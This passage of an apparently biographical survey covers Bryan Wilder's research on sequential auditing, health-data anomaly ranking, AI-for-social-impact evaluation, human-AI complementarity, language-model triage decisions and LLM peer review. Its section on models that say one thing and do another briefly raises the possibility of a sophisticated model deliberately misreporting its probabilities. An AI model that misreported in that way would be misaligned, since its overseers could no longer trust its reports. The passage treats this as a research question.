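An auditor who monitors ten hospitals or demographic groups at once would normally have to raise the threshold from 20 to 200 to keep false alarms at 5 percent. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) extends the test by Chugg and colleagues by combining the stakes from all the groups. This finds a problem much sooner when it affects many groups, and takes about as long as the usual approach when it affects few. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) also uses betting, but builds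 on a different earlier test.

### Monitoring public health data

Wilder has also worked on monitoring health data with Ananya Joshi, who finished her doctorate with him in 2025, and his colleague Roni Rosenfeld. They belonged to Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon research group that collects health data from across the United States. Delphi receives up to 5 million new data points a day, and its reviewers search counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths for signs of outbreaks or reporting errors.

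Conventional monitoring systems send an alert whenever a number crosses a threshold. When Delphi tried this, it got tens of thousands of alerts, and the reviewers went back to browsing a dashboard by hand. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced the dashboard. The system scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, then lists the most unusual first. Reviewers work down the list for as long as it seems worthwhile and decide what each anomaly means.

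In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as with the dashboard, and 5 times as many as with a prototype that only displayed the top-ranked data. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. The 54-fold gain is over manual browsing, not the "traditional alert-based methods" named in the abstract, so it does not measure ranking against a working alert system.

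The evaluation also had only a few reviewers, who had helped design the system. It measured how quickly they recorded events, not whether health departments responded to outbreaks sooner. In about 14 percent of the events they evaluated, the real source was a data point near the one the algorithm had picked, which is a good reason to keep people involved. Joshi and colleagues think events nobody looks at are far more common than events reviewers misjudge. Those missed events are also the errors that public health experts most want to reduce.

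## Public views on AI and work on language models, 2020 to 2026

### Judging research on AI for social impact

Like the Delphi evaluation, many studies in AI for social impact do not measure whether people end up better off. In an October 2025 position paper, *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Angela Zhou of the University of Southern California called for higher standards. They also argued that the field gives too little credit to useful work that does not fit its idea of a perfect project.

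In the ideal project, researchers invent a new method for a partner organization and then deploy it. Wilder and Zhou point to the review criteria of special tracks at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, which favor both novelty and deployment. Reviewers accept other work too, but a project with both is the clearest way to score well. Researchers therefore have a reason to steer a partner toward a problem that needs a new algorithm, even if a standard one would solve the partner's most urgent problem. Wilder and Zhou give no figures on which papers reviewers accept, so it is hard to say how often researchers do this.

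They want conferences to credit applied work that has no new method if readers can learn something from it about machine learning in use, such as whether better predictions led to better outcomes or why an obvious approach did not suit the partner. They think a model that mainly interests doctors belongs in a medical journal, but that hiring and promotion committees in machine learning should still count the work.

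Wilder and Zhou would also credit methods that nobody has deployed yet but that are likely to change how practitioners work. Deployment depends partly on luck, since in sensitive fields a few officials may decide whether to use a method. Simple methods have an advantage because a nonprofit has to maintain the system after the students who built it leave. Wilder and Zhou therefore ask researchers to compare complex models with very simple ones, even predictions from a single variable, and ask reviewers not to penalize a paper when the simple model does well.

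Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers who deploy a system owe the participants a careful test. A small pilot can show whether a system is workable, but researchers should label it as a pilot and not make its effect on outcomes their main claim. Before a randomized trial, they should calculate how many participants they need to detect a plausible effect. They should also publicly register their outcomes and analysis, including how they will look for groups that benefit more than others, so that they can't search the results until something looks significant. Many journals require registration for field experiments, but machine learning conferences do not. Wilder and Zhou want conferences to at least make authors declare whether they registered.

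Researchers also need to justify their choice of outcome. Health projects often measure engagement with messages because a digital platform already records it. The maternal health trial in India, for example, measured listening. Researchers then need evidence that engagement improves health, or they may have to collect better data.

Algorithms that allocate help are harder to test. Choosing one person means passing over another, so an ideal trial would randomly assign some populations to the algorithm and others to a different way of allocating help, but a single nonprofit may serve only one population. Newer statistical methods can estimate from one population whether an algorithm picks people who benefit more, though they need extra assumptions. In 2023, Wilder, Tambe and others published work on evaluating trials of allocation algorithms.

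If a partner will not randomize, researchers often compare outcomes before and after launch. Suppose attendance at a clinic was 50, 52 and 54 percent in the three months before launch, and 55, 56 and 57 percent in the three months after. The average rose by 4 points. But if the earlier trend had continued, attendance would have been 56, 58 and 60 percent, so the system may have reduced attendance by an average of 2 points. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report at least the earlier trend and any change in the people served.

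Wilder and Zhou disagree with researchers who would leave this work to departments and journals in fields such as health, or to specialist meetings that combine machine learning with one field. They argue that practical problems improve machine learning itself, and that splitting up the work would hide lessons that apply across fields. They also respond to the worry that readers will look down on papers reviewed under special criteria, arguing that different contributions need different criteria. They think the impact statements that major conferences already require are useful but insufficient, because concern for impact should shape the whole project.

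Their answer about careers is less satisfying. A mentor might sensibly tell a young researcher to pursue only projects likely to produce both a new method and a deployment. Wilder and Zhou reply that researchers who advertise the high stakes of their work have a moral obligation to the people it affects, even if meeting it does their careers some harm. This is a lot to ask of people without secure jobs. Wilder and Zhou recognize that individuals cannot fix the incentives alone, and call for authors, reviewers and conferences to act together.

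In an undated AI2050 interview with Schmidt Sciences, given after his selection as a fellow in December 2022, Wilder was asked how AI for high-stakes social settings differs from other AI. He said it needs a sound conceptual and empirical basis because researchers have to understand when a system will work and when it won't. He said they also have to ask which stakeholders should define the project's goals, how the system will fit in with human decision makers, and how people will react to it, and that the answers often matter more than any technical choice. He advised researchers working with community organizations to find the real bottleneck first, since there is no point in building an elaborate system for a secondary problem.

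### Human-AI complementarity

Wilder had been studying how models can work with human decision makers since his internship with Horvitz and Kamar. A person sometimes makes a more accurate team with a model that is less accurate alone. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of clear and faint scans, and a pathologist reads 95 percent of the clear ones correctly but 60 percent of the faint ones. Model A gets 90 percent of the clear scans and 80 percent of the faint ones right, while model B gets 60 and 90 percent. Alone, A is more accurate, at 85 percent overall to B's 75. But if the pathologist reads the clear scans and the model reads the faint ones, the team is right 87.5 percent of the time with A and 92.5 percent with B.

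A developer can produce a model like B by training it, together with a rule for which cases go to the person, to reduce the team's errors. If the pathologist reads the clear scans, the model's mistakes on them don't affect the team's results, so training concentrates on the faint ones. As in decision-focused learning, the training aims to improve the final result rather than the model's own accuracy.

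*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, reports experiments on two tasks. The first was to sort images of galaxies into five classes. A single volunteer's label served as the human judgment, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. The second was to detect whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 images. A panel working under time pressure provided the human judgments, and a pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct answers. People had given all these answers beforehand, so the experiments could not show how anyone would respond to a model's advice.

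They also relied on cases with known answers, which people often lack when they start using a model. A scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast a hundred experiments and compare its forecasts with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), Yewon Byun, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, and Wilder worked out when she can still be sure of benefiting from the model.

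If the scientist knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help her. Without that knowledge, it matters a great deal whether she and the model tend to err in the same direction. Let θ be the true result and φ_H her forecast. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between her errors and the model's. When errors are normally distributed, she can guarantee a lower mean squared error only if

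γ < δ · Var(φ_H|θ)/Var(φ_H).

The fraction on the right is the share of variation in her forecasts that is noise. If that share is one fifth and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.1. The better she forecasts, the smaller the share, and the less overlap in errors she can tolerate. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. She then takes the part of the model's forecast that her own does not predict and moves her forecast slightly in that direction.

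Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and on the results of 43 social science experiments. With a plain prompt, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments. They also tried prompts that told the model to correct human errors, argue against the usual view or use different information. Only the prompt to argue against the usual view made the correlation negative, and only on the experiments. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the error by about 6 percent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench, the reduction was less than 1 percent with every prompt.

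The ForecastBench correlation probably overstates how much people and models share the same blind spots, because every forecaster errs in the same direction when something happens that almost nobody expected. Still, a person looking for help needs a model whose errors differ from their own. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should train models directly for this, since prompts rarely achieved it.

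### How language models weigh risks

Horvitz, Wilder and Wilder's student Khurram Yamin have also studied decisions by language models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that study, ChatGPT Health was given written descriptions of patients and recommended an emergency department for only 48 percent of clear emergencies.

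It may have failed to recognize the emergencies, or it may have recognized them but put too much weight on avoiding unnecessary visits. To separate these explanations, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and asked in a separate query what the patient should do. If a missed emergency costs c_FN and an unnecessary referral costs c_FP, a model should refer the patient whenever the probability is above

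c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Yamin and colleagues also found the threshold that best fit a model's decisions, then calculated the relative severity of the two errors that it implied.

They tested six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, each at three reasoning settings. The main analysis had 576 cases, including 64 emergencies. Given one emergency and one other case, all the models ranked the emergency higher 95 to 99 percent of the time. With no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12 to 28 percent of the other patients. ChatGPT Health had unnecessarily referred about 10 percent.

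ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This suggests that much of the problem was how the model weighed the two errors, which a hospital can change with a sentence in the prompt. The weighting does not explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the version in the earlier study is no longer available.

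The evidence is also limited because the 576 cases include 16 versions of each patient description, which vary details such as race and sex. The 64 emergencies therefore come from only four descriptions. In a broader analysis of 1,248 cases, which counted uncertain cases as emergencies, the pattern was similar, with a gain of about 30 percent.

Models varied in how well they followed stated priorities. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on mostly came close to the requested cost ratio, while Claude models moved toward it but not as far. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed. Yamin and colleagues recommend stating priorities in plain language and testing a model across a range of priorities. If a user states none, the system should ask or use a clearly stated default that favors safety.

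Asking a model about its priorities is a poor way to discover them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks where they could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. At GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, its stated priorities matched 24 percent of its decisions, while priorities inferred from its behavior matched 82 percent. The gap was much smaller for Llama 4 Scout, at 55 and 61 percent.

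Inferring costs this way depends on the probabilities models report. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models. They note that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

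In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that when six small models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. After training on worked calculations, three of them made this error less than 2 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problem, but more often when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form. Separate training also taught the models to decline to decide when a prompt left out a cost needed for the decision.

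Wilder does not appear to have made public statements on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation, apart from his research on whether models follow their users' priorities.

### Language models in science

Social scientists have begun asking language models to answer surveys as particular people would. These answers, a form of synthetic data, are cheap to produce but may be wrong. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025), by Wilder and colleagues, presents a way to use such data without assuming they are accurate. That October, Wilder (2025) explained on the social network Bluesky that the method pairs real observations with synthetic ones and uses both in a method-of-moments framework, which chooses the estimate that best fits certain averages in the data.

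For example, suppose a researcher surveys 100 people and 60 percent support a policy. A language model gives 70 percent when it simulates the same 100 people and 66 percent when it simulates 10,000 people from the whole population. Because the model exaggerates support in both simulations, the difference between them still suggests that the 100 people are 4 points more favorable than the population. The researcher can therefore lower the estimate from 60 toward 56 percent.

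How far to lower it depends on how closely the real and simulated answers match in the 100 pairs. If their correlation is 0.8, the best adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by about 63 percent, which is equivalent to surveying about 2.7 times as many people. If there is no correlation, the researcher should ignore the simulations. The real sample still has to represent the population, because the researcher cannot use the model to find out whom the survey missed.

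In November 2025, after giving talks at MIT and Harvard on science with synthetic data, Wilder wrote that he was "more convinced than ever that there's nuanced issues to navigate here."

He has been more openly critical of using language models to review scientific papers. In May 2025, when AAAI was trying out reviews written by a language model, Wilder warned in *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing* that authors would learn what the model rated highly and change their research to suit it. Suppose a paper needs two favorable reviews out of three, and each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of favoring it. Its chance of acceptance is then 50 percent. If one reviewer is a language model and the author knows it will review the paper favorably, the chance rises to 75 percent. If the model is certain to review it unfavorably, the chance falls to 25 percent. An author can avoid one person's preferences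 by submitting elsewhere or getting different reviewers, but can't avoid the biases of a model that reviews every paper.

Wilder was less worried about using models for narrower tasks, such as finding errors in proofs. He asked for careful study of what a reviewing model rates highly and open access to the model so outsiders could test it. He also wanted conferences to avoid rewarding a single set of preferences on questions where researchers disagree.

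A little over a year later, Wilder wrote in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that language models had become better than the current review process at judging whether a paper is sound, though he did not claim they were better than the best human reviewers. As an area chair for NeurIPS, he found most reviews of little help in deciding on a paper. He still worried about taste, even though models had improved, and he valued the randomness of human review because it gives unusual ideas a chance.

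He therefore proposed that language models certify papers as sound, and that separate recommendation systems, each trained on the taste of one researcher or group, direct readers to the important ones. Readers could subscribe to the systems they found useful. This would avoid a single gatekeeper, but many of the systems would probably run on the same few models. Like the forecasters in his work with Byun, they would add much less if they tended to make the same mistakes.
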